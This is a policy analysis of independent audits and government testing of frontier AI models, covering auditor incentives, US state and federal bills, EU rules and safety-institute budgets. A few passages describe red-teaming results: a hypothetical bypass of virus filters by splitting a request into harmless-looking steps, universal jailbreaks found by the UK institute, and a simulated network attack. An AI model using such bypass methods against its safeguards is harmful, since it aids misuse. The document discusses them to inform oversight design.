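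Under the ordinary system, the audits were very unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements. Independent engineers measured the same pollutants and found that auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

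The ordinary system already had rules that sound strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for an inaccurate report.

The researchers gave about half the plants, chosen at random, a different system:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
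- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit if they were in the more accurate half and as little as 35,000 if they were in the least accurate quarter.

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they showed the same improvement under the new one, so the gain did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, and the dirtiest plants had cut the most.

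The new system did not end false reporting. The researchers introduced its four parts as a package, so they could not separate their effects. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Re-checks alone give auditors weak incentives if a reputation for leniency still wins them business, and assignment alone achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of the work.

### From 473 factories to a handful of AI companies

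Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. In the first year, they had 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants to match at random, but an AI regulator might have five developers and four qualified firms, some with conflicts of interest. Assignment would hardly be random, and the same firms would keep auditing the same companies. But even if an official simply picked the best-qualified firm, auditors would gain nothing from leniency, because Dunmore would no longer control the choice.

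The re-checks are harder to carry over. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later, and a second auditor can count the names in Dunmore's access log. But two honest assessors may disagree about whether D4's filters are good enough, and a bonus for agreement would encourage them to guess each other's opinions. Re-checks and accuracy bonuses therefore suit the yearly compliance audit much better than the adequacy assessment.

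Gujarat's regulator also punished polluters, cutting off utilities at about 10 percent of the plants in the year before the trial, so plant owners had good reason to care what an honest auditor would report. An AI regulator would need to show that it acts on unfavorable reports before audits could have the same effect on developers.

The finding about prices applies readily to AI audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so a regulator that sees one sold for $200,000 should ask what work the auditor skipped.

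Credit ratings before the 2008 crash show what can happen when clients choose their own auditors. Banks paid rating agencies to grade packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a grade could go to a more compliant agency. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* argues that a market of licensed AI auditors would fail in the same way. He notes that the rating agencies were also government-certified, but their penalties came a decade or so later and never threatened their survival.

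Delay changes the calculation considerably. At a 10 percent discount rate, Dunmore's fees are worth about $19 million today, and losing a $60 million license in ten years costs about $23 million in today's money. Marsh Lane would gain from leniency unless its chance of being caught was above 82 percent.

Scholl's argument is strong against a system in which developers can shop for assessors, but weaker against one in which auditors are assigned, because the Gujarat trial improved private auditors' reports by changing who chose and paid the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

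### Stock, jobs and future access

Some evaluators are nonprofits that do not depend on audit fees, but developers can still influence them by refusing access to the next model after a harsh report. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between companies and evaluators. Some groups are less vulnerable than others. In the discussion of *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a Redwood Research writer says that losing the group's official relationships with developers would be a setback but would not threaten its existence.

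Evaluators tend to come from AI companies or move to them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) explains that people who leave a developer often hold shares they cannot sell for some time, so an auditor with such shares could lose money by reporting a fault. An auditor might also hope to work for the developer. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and it ignored signs of fraud.

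Evaluators have written their own independence standard, AEF-1, through an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds serious gaps in it. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The paper also finds that the standard cannot deal with the promise of future access.

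A law could close most of these gaps. It could require audit staff to sell their shares in developers, or at least bar them from auditing companies whose shares they own. It could also make auditors wait a year or two before taking a job at a company they have audited. Compulsory audits would reduce the concern about future access, and having an official assign the auditor would reduce it further.

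Auditors also depend on employees who feel free to talk. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. An audit law should specify which information employees may give an auditor and forbid companies from punishing them for giving it.

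### California's registry and credentials

California's rules on who may audit AI have two tiers, a compulsory registry under AB 1405 and a voluntary credential under SB 813.

From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California. To register, an auditor must give the state its contact details, certifications, services, operating procedures and a list of the laws under which it conducts audits (Mondaq, 2026). It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer it to the attorney general.

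AB 1405 has three main rules on independence. Auditors may not take on work where a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. If a developer's head of security joined an audit firm in March, she could not audit that developer's security until the following March. The 12-month rule does not appear to cover moves in the other direction, so the firm's lead auditor could write a favorable report on the developer and start work there the next week.

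The law also defines covered audits fairly narrowly. The definition includes checks of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of Dunmore's framework under SB 53 would probably qualify, but a laboratory that only tested D4's knowledge of viruses might not have to register.

Under SB 813, a registered auditor can apply for designation as an IVO. The Government Operations Agency will judge whether applicants can assess AI risks, employ enough experts, manage conflicts and work free of the audited company's control. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may charge the company reasonable market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the results. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation and consider grounds such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and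 weak cybersecurity.

The ban on result-based payment protects auditors' independence less than it seems to. In the earlier example, Marsh Lane would have received this year's $5 million fee whatever it found. Its reason to be lenient was the prospect of five more years of work, which Dunmore could still give to another auditor under the ban.

Governor Newsom's September order, Executive Order N-9-26, requires the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, eight months before the legal deadline. The registry should also open in 2027, though Mondaq gives both May 1 and December 1 as the deadline. The order set a November 16, 2026 deadline for recommendations on whether IVOs should work inside frontier companies and verify their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.

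Neither law requires developers to buy an audit, so the system regulates auditors but lets companies decide whether to hire them. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but does not license auditors. A state that required audits and licensed auditors would give developers a reason to buy audits and would have some control over their quality.

Even a compulsory audit by an independent auditor can achieve little if the law requires auditors to examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), which sets out eight conditions for success, warns that a badly designed audit system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

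### Licenses under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for an IVO license would have to list its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors, and explain how it would order fixes and check them. Once licensed, it would have to report its funding and audit its own staff and leaders for industry ties. Expert panels could advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licenses.

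The U.S. House of Representatives text lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke a license:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified fall short of the required standard, unless the developer failed to make an adequate fix that it had recommended.
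- Its methods become obsolete.
- It breaks its other duties under the Act.

The rule on models that fall short gives an IVO a reason to report every weakness it can find, which helps offset the wish to please a client. It could also produce long reports in which serious faults are hard to spot among minor ones. Under the rule on obsolete methods, a careful IVO could lose its license only because models changed, so a short period to update its methods would be fairer.

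The bill would bar a developer from hiring a yearly compliance auditor if either had a financial interest in the other, and from tying the auditor's payment to the results. The ban on financial interests does not mention the auditor's employees, whose conflicts need only be disclosed in the report. For IVOs, the bill leaves the detailed conflict rules to the Under Secretary.

Dunmore would still choose its own IVO and compliance auditor. The fee the bill lets the Under Secretary collect from developers covers only the cost of the public register, so Congress would probably have to amend the bill to create a payment pool. Officials could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, similar to the re-checks in Gujarat, but the bill has no equivalent for compliance audits.

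### Whether verifiers should be immune from lawsuits

The bill would protect a licensed IVO from nearly every lawsuit over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the Act and the government's rules could not be found to have committed willful misconduct. Victims also could not demand the IVO's documents until a court had ruled on any motion to dismiss.

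The best argument for giving independent verification organizations (IVOs) immunity from liability is that few would take the job without it. An IVO with $20 million a year in income could not pay for a billion-dollar catastrophe or easily buy insurance against it. It might refuse the riskiest clients, which most need an assessor, or write reports too cautious to be useful. The developer also built the model, controls it and has far more money to compensate victims.

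Lawsuits would put little pressure on an IVO because catastrophes are rare, though critics can object that immunity removes one of the few pressures on a private assessor that a developer has chosen and paid. Suppose that leniency added a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe and that a court could take all $60 million of the IVO's assets. The expected cost to the IVO would be $60,000 a year, against a $5 million fee. The threat of losing its license would matter far more, since officials can revoke a license without waiting for a disaster.

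Immunity does more harm when an IVO lies. If an IVO hid a known flaw in D4 and hackers then used it to destroy $3 billion of equipment without injuring anyone, the owners could not sue the IVO, because the exception does not cover property damage. They would also lose the chance to learn through a lawsuit what the IVO had known. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations, but its enforcement section sets fines only for developers.

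Congress could protect IVOs from liability for honest mistakes and still let victims sue one that knowingly misled the government, including for property damage. A cap on compensation, perhaps ten times the yearly fee, would keep the risk insurable. The bill gives compliance auditors no immunity, although they too could face lawsuits after a catastrophe. Congress should decide deliberately whether to treat them differently from IVOs.

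### The EU's test for outside evaluators

The EU's voluntary code of practice asks companies to bring in "independent external evaluators" for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. Evaluators must have expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect confidential business information.

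These criteria are sensible, but they cover only skill and secrecy, so a firm that earned all its income from Dunmore could meet them all. The exception for companies that find nobody suitable is also generous, because the company judges its own search. Europe could strengthen the code by having the AI Office publish a list of acceptable evaluators. A company using the exception would then have to explain why none of them was suitable.

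### How many auditors there are

No register of qualified AI auditors exists yet, so any count is an estimate. CNBC describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Redwood Research, SaferAI and Far.ai also do relevant work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) called the wider field of AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc.

Suppose ten capable groups each have 15 qualified people, who spend half their time on audits and the rest on research. That is equivalent to 75 full-time auditors. If a quarter of the people have conflicts of interest, such as shares in an AI developer or a recent job at one, the total falls to about 56.

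Suppose also that six companies fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier. A compliance audit might take eight people six months, or four person-years, and a continuous adequacy assessment might need a permanent team of 12. Each company would then need 16 person-years of work a year, or 96 for all six. The supply would cover a little over half of that. The real figures could easily be half or double these, but the gap is wide enough that a legislature should plan for a shortage.

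Compliance audits could grow fastest, because checking logs and records is close to what accountants already do. California's AB 1405 treats licensed accounting firms as meeting some of its independence and reporting rules. Those firms may have consulting contracts with the companies they would audit, so the ban on conflicts of interest still has to apply to them. Specialists in biology or cyberattacks are harder to replace, though the FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract to them while remaining responsible for the result.

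A shortage of assessors also weakens the threat of revocation. If Dunmore's IVO were one of only two in the country, officials would hesitate to take its license because several developers could be left without an assessor. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few remain, and that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000. Congress could let the Under Secretary impose penalties between a warning and revocation, such as suspending the lead partner, barring the IVO from taking new clients for a year, or fining it several times its fee. Officials would be more likely to use these, so Marsh Lane would have more reason to fear being caught.

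## Dividing the work between the institute and private auditors

A government that wants outside checks on AI developers can test the models itself, license and supervise private auditors, write the methods auditors use, or review the auditors' reports and issue a certificate. Most proposals combine two or more of these jobs.

To see what each design would catch, suppose Dunmore has finished D5, the successor to D4, and plans to release it on October 1. D5 has three problems that Dunmore has not disclosed:

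- A biologist can get past its virus filters in about five hours by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps.
- It can take over a type of controller used in power stations. Only people with access to classified information know how many American plants depend on that controller.
- In August, staff ran hacking exercises on it without monitoring.

### Government tests the model itself

The American AI Security Act would assign the testing to the NSA, the US codebreaking and cybersecurity agency. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026. MeriTalk reports that a developer would have to give the NSA each covered model before its first release, and any substantially modified version before releasing it. The developer would also hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. The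 review would take 30 days and could be extended by another 30.

If Dunmore submitted D5 on September 1, the NSA would have until October 1, or October 31 with the extension. Its staff could recognize the danger of the power-station attack better than any private auditor. The review covers biological weapons, so they might also find the filter trick, but the agency would probably have to borrow biologists. They would probably miss the August exercises, since testing a model does not show how the company treated it a month earlier.

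Dunmore would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing D5. If the agency missed its deadline, Dunmore could release the model anyway. This rule keeps a slow office from blocking a product, but it also means an understaffed office approves models by default. If six companies each matched Anthropic's 2026 pace of about 14 launches a year, they would submit about 84 models annually. About seven reviews would be under way at any time if each took 30 days, and about 14 if each took 60. If each review needed eight testers, the NSA would need between 55 and 110 people for this work alone.

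Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938) would put the testing in the U.S. Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Dunmore would have to hand over D5's code, training data and weights on request. The department would attack the model with teams as skilled as sophisticated criminals, then give Dunmore a report on the risks. But the bill sets no pass mark and no deadline for finishing the tests, so Dunmore could release D5 on October 1 as long as it was taking part in the testing. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would send Congress a plan covering certification and licensing, based on the test results.

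On September 29, 2026, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a third bill by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) identifies the bill as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026.

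The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz said this gave the board and the department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws. He is working on his own catastrophic risk bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar.

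Warner had introduced a milder bill in July, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (S.5061). The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) describes it as creating a mandatory secure testing environment, but the bill mandates only access. King & Spalding, a law firm, notes that the bill would not let the government block a release or make a company fix anything.

| Text | Who tests | Access before release | Can the tester hold up a release? |
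|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (House bill) | NSA | 30 days, possibly 30 more | Generally yes, unless it misses its deadline |
| S.5061 (Senate bill) | NSA | At least 21 days | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Senate bill) | AI Safety Board | At least 45 days | It could enforce technical standards |
| S.2938 (Senate bill) | Energy Department | No set period | No, if the developer takes part |
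| EU AI Act (in force) | AI Office or experts it appoints | None | Its testing power is not tied to release |

The EU's AI Office tests general-purpose models only in certain cases. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model when the company's documents are not enough to show whether the company complies with the law, or to investigate systemic risk, especially after a warning from the EU's panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts and demand access through the model's programming interface or by other means, including source code. D5 would reach European customers on October 1 without any test by the AI Office, which might open an evaluation later if a scientist reported the filter trick. This approach needs far fewer staff than testing every model, but some harm may occur before an evaluation begins.

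Developers can also find it hard to respond to government testers whose evidence is secret. In June 2026, the federal government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5, citing national security. As Gillian Hadfield recounted in the Washington Examiner, Anthropic disputed that the technique behind the order was dangerous, and said that rival models could do the same and that officials had shown it almost none of their evidence. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Senate Democrats complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). If the NSA held up D5 over the power-station attack, Dunmore would need at least a few employees with security clearances to see the evidence and fix the model.

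### Government licenses and supervises the auditors

The FRONTIER Act would leave the testing to a licensed IVO. Dunmore's IVO would already be working at the company in August and would have a good chance of finding the unmonitored exercises in the logs. It could hire biologists to attack the filters, but it would probably not recognize the power-station attack as dangerous, because its staff would lack the classified information. Gottheimer makes a similar argument for his own bill, saying outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace a government review.

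The IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the Under Secretary to review every incident report that a developer files, but it does not require anyone in that office to review the IVO's report. A report describing the August exercises could therefore go unread there while the company responded to its own assessor.

American accounting shows what supervision of private auditors can add. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Inspectors select audits and check whether the files support the auditor's opinion. In 46 percent of the audits they examined in 2023, and 39 percent in 2024, the auditors had not gathered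 enough evidence. Inspectors tend to pick risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Still, accountants have much more settled methods than AI evaluators do, and their mistakes came to light because inspectors reviewed the files.

Inspection also seems to improve audits. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign firms that audit US-listed companies. Firms in countries that admitted the board's inspectors reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls, and more doubts about whether clients would survive, than firms in countries that did not.

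The board's inspections have also been compromised. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then reviewed and improved some of those files before the inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams. An AI office would face the same risk because the field is so small that officials, auditors and developers all recruit from one another.

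The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary demand an IVO's supporting materials, so Congress would only need to add a duty to inspect them. Because the top tier has perhaps six developers, officials could re-examine every assessment each year, whereas the accounting board examines a small fraction of audits.

### The institute writes the methods

Suppose two IVOs examine D5's filters. One has its biologists spend three hours trying to get past them and reports no weakness, while the other gives its biologists a week and reports a serious one. Both followed the plans they submitted for their licenses. A common method could set the testers' qualifications, the hours they spend and how they report results, so that officials could compare D5 with a rival's model.

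The June 2026 draft gave much of this work to CAISI. Hadfield wrote that CAISI, working with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts, would decide what counts as "acceptable" risk. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) gives CAISI a smaller part:

- The draft itself defines acceptable mitigation, using the same comparison of benefits and risks as the July bill.
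- CAISI's director would apply that definition when licensing IVOs, and would set minimum requirements for their audits.
- The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the director, could set thresholds and methods for developers' own frameworks.
- The White House office and security agencies would advise on the methods CAISI uses for its own evaluations.

The draft required the director to find an applicant's plan adequate for each category of catastrophic risk, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An IVO with excellent hackers but no biologists would have failed that test. The July bill requires only that the plan be adequate overall, so an official could more easily overlook such a gap.

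The July bill does not mention CAISI, so nothing in it connects the Under Secretary's requirements for assessments to the government body that already tests models. The bill also gives the Secretary of Commerce a reason not to publish methods. Before issuing a final emergency order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment that applies any relevant methods the Secretary has published, but can skip the assessment if the Secretary has published none.

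When test methods are written down, developers can train for the test. Dunmore could teach D5 to refuse the published virus questions without fixing the filter trick. The institute can reduce this risk by publishing the procedure but keeping the questions secret and replacing them often. But it could not publish a method for finding the power-station attack without showing attackers which controllers matter. A standards body that never visits Dunmore would also not learn about the August exercises. Whether an auditor finds them would depend on whether the standard required auditors to review internal testing.

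### The institute reviews reports and issues the certificate

None of these American bills would have an institute certify frontier models. The June draft came closest. Under it, CAISI would have received and reviewed the IVOs' reports, referred problems to the Attorney General, and published summaries of findings across companies, but it would not have issued a certificate for D5. According to Roll Call, Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, told reporters on September 29 that the industry might work under "some sort of a certification", possibly like the international standards for quality management. Those standards certify that a company follows a process but don't certify the quality of its product.

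Under a certificate scheme, Dunmore's IVO might send the institute its report in mid-September. If the report described the filter trick, the institute could withhold the certificate until Dunmore fixed the problem. If the IVO had missed the August exercises, the institute would probably miss them too, and its certificate would make D5 look better checked than it was.

Aviation has relied on a similar arrangement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new aircraft design, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing's program let the company select and manage those employees. At the time of the 737 MAX, the program had about 1,500 of them, overseen by an FAA office of a few dozen people.

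The MAX had a new flight control system, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing first limited each movement to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. Important FAA officials did not learn of the change. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor, and faulty readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

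Pressure on the delegated staff was part of the problem. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, which congressional investigators later published, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do this work and forbade companies to interfere with them.

The comparison is inexact because an IVO is more independent than a Boeing employee, but it applies most directly to changes made after a review. If Dunmore gave D5 new tools a week after the certificate, the institute would be vouching for a system it had never seen, much as the FAA was with the stronger MCAS. A certificate should therefore lapse when the model or its safeguards change, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audit findings. The institute should also repeat some of the tests itself, since it cannot learn what a report omits by reading it.

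### What the institutes do now

Warner told Reuters in September that British protocols could be a template for American law, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'* (2026). Those protocols are voluntary, and AISI tests unreleased models with companies' agreement. By the end of 2025, it had tested more than 30 leading models, including released ones.

Britain's AISI has tested companies' models and found weaknesses in their safeguards. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The o1 model solved 45 percent of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model. In 2025, OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes. That December, AISI reported finding a universal jailbreak,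 one that works across many requests, in every system it had tested. But the expert time needed to find one had risen from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

In April 2026, AISI tested the preview of Anthropic's Mythos. It was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result does not show that Mythos could break into a well-defended company.

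Neither AISI nor CAISI issues safety certificates, and no other national AI safety institute appears to certify frontier models. AISI said early on that it was not a regulator, that it would not declare any system safe, and that developers remained responsible for their release decisions. The 2024 joint reports carried a similar warning. Part of the reason is that testers who fail to get past a model's filters in a week have not shown that it can't be done. Companies might also stop volunteering models to an institute that could publicly refuse to certify them.

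China's internet regulator approves chatbots, and companies must complete a security assessment and register before offering a generative AI service to the public. Much of the assessment concerns banned content, including political content, so it is a poor model for an audit of catastrophic risk.

### Which body should do what

D5's three problems show how differently the designs perform.

| Design | Filter trick | Power-station attack | Unmonitored exercises |
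|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests the model | Likely to find it, with enough biologists | Likely to find it | Likely to miss them |
| Government licenses auditors | Likely to find it | Likely to miss it | Likely to find them |
| Institute writes the methods | Depends on the method | Likely to miss it | Depends on whether the standard covers internal testing |
| Institute certifies from reports | Finds it if the auditor did | Likely to miss it | Finds them if the auditor did |

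A legislature could combine the first two designs, since each covers the other's gaps. The IVO could examine the company all year, while government testers with clearances ran a short test limited to dangers that require secret knowledge to test for. If both worked at Dunmore in September, the government test would not have to delay the release. The government testers could tell the IVO only that D5 needed stronger protection against attacks on industrial equipment, and the IVO could then check that Dunmore had provided it. Another option, proposed in S.2938, is for independent third parties to conduct classified assessments "to the extent feasible".

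Government testing can also be captured, because agencies that want to use a model may not judge it neutrally. The NSA both spies and defends, so a model that is unusually good at breaking into foreign networks is useful to it. It has reason to report D5's flaw but also to keep quiet about a few others. Private auditors have a simpler motive, since their clients pay them. If both test a model, the developer would have to win over two bodies with different interests, though both could still miss the same problem.

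An institute that advises companies also has trouble judging them. If AISI helped Dunmore rebuild its virus filters in July and then had to certify them in September, failing them would partly mean faulting its own advice. Dunmore's engineers would also be less candid in July if they expected the same people to grade them. The June draft gave CAISI both roles. It would have partnered with industry on reliability while licensing and disciplining the auditors.

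To encourage candor, that draft would have barred any government in the United States from regulating a company's activity based on information the company gave CAISI under CAISI's general duties. Those duties included receiving audit reports and referring problems to the Attorney General, so the clause, read literally, could have blocked enforcement based on the audit reports. Congress could limit the protection to information that companies volunteer outside an audit.

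Congress faced a larger version of this conflict in nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated it until a 1974 law split it up and gave regulation to a separate commission. A small AI institute may not have enough experts to staff two separate bodies. It could at least bar anyone who advised a company on a safeguard from judging that safeguard for a year or two, and have a different office decide on any certificate.

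CAISI and its counterparts are best suited to writing test methods, repeating a sample of the auditors' work and running the classified tests with the security agencies. Licensing and inspecting auditors is ordinary regulatory work that the Under Secretary's office could do, if the law required it to consult the institute. For now, nobody should certify a frontier model as safe. An official statement that a named auditor examined a named version of a model, with a list of the auditor's findings, would be accurate and still useful to customers.

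### Recognizing another country's audit

Dunmore will release D5 in several countries at once and would prefer a single audit. The FRONTIER Act has no procedure for accepting a foreign audit, although its definition of an IVO does not appear to stop a British evaluator from applying for an American license. The EU's AI Act allows agreements under which foreign bodies can check high-risk products, but these do not cover its duties for general-purpose models.

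Regulators have made mutual recognition work for drug factory inspections. The United States and the EU agreed in 2017 to rely on each other's inspections, but the US Food and Drug Administration first assessed how inspectors worked in each of the 28 member states, finishing in July 2019. It can still inspect European factories itself.

Chinese audits of companies listed in the United States show the risk of going without that evidence. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept the American accounting board from fully inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020, Congress threatened to remove the firms' clients from American stock exchanges, and the board gained full access in 2022. In its first reports, on the local affiliates of KPMG and PwC, it found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it examined.

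Recognition can also fail after years of trust. Other countries had relied heavily on the FAA's judgment of Boeing aircraft, but after the second MAX crash, China and the EU grounded the plane before the United States did. The EU's aviation regulator then did its own review and cleared the plane about two months after the FAA.

For AI, governments could share evidence before they try to share verdicts. If British testers and an American IVO each tried 300 times to get past D5's filters and never succeeded, their combined results would lower the highest plausible failure rate from about 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. This works only if both teams tested the same version with the same filters but used different prompts. Each government would also need access to the other's working papers. Classified results would be the hardest to share, even between allies.

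Verdicts are harder to exchange because countries' audits assess different things. An Illinois audit checks compliance with the law's section on frameworks, so a European official would learn little from it about whether D5's remaining risk is acceptable. Governments would also have to stop competing to test models first, as the White House reportedly did in September when it asked companies to hold new models back from AISI. In the joint tests of 2024, both institutes avoided this by testing the same model during the same weeks.

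## Giving the institute powers, money and independence

A certificate from a national AI safety institute gives little assurance if the company could have refused to hand over the model, or if a minister could have suppressed a bad result. The institute needs a legal right to demand access, secure facilities, skilled staff, steady funding, a director who is protected from dismissal over unwelcome findings, and a duty to publish its results. The American, British and EU bodies each lack some of these.

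| | American center (CAISI, now CAISSI) | British AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to demand a model | None | None | Yes, since August 2026, with fines for refusal |
| Money | About $15 million in 2026, including a loan | Roughly $80–90 million a year, with £120 million more announced | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work |
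| Leadership | Acting director, who also runs NIST | Two directors, inside a ministry | A Commission official |
| Publishing | Officials halted model assessments in June 2026 | Frequent, but not required | No general duty |

Two comparisons of American and British funding give similar figures for AISI's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press investigation by Garance Burke, puts the American allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies some $80 million for AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, counts $15 million because the center is also drawing on a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It puts AISI's budget at almost six times that, or just under $90 million. The extra £120 million comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils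 Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't specify how many years it covers.

The EU's 125 staff also handle research, industrial policy and the rules for other kinds of AI, so the number available to test models is much smaller.

### The American center in 2026

In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the center's director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Since then Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has also been the center's acting director.

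In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. The center went on testing models for the government, according to a Wall Street Journal account reprinted in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt may have had exceptions, since the center's July results for GLM-5.2 came out. But members of Congress asked about the missing reports in August, and Burke described the halt as continuing in November.

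Burke also reported that White House officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of their offices. Two former officials told her this anonymously, so it is less certain than the budget or the vacancy. The White House did not answer her specific questions, but said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned his science and technology advisers to report on risks.

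Critics told Burke that officials might change or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. In the longer Spanish version of her story in El Comercio, Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asks what government testers are for if officials also encourage companies to build their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders.

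An institute can work closely with political leaders and still publish warnings. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a warning from AISI, and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that he asked the institute to publish it. The resulting *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), signed by AISI's two directors, says that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

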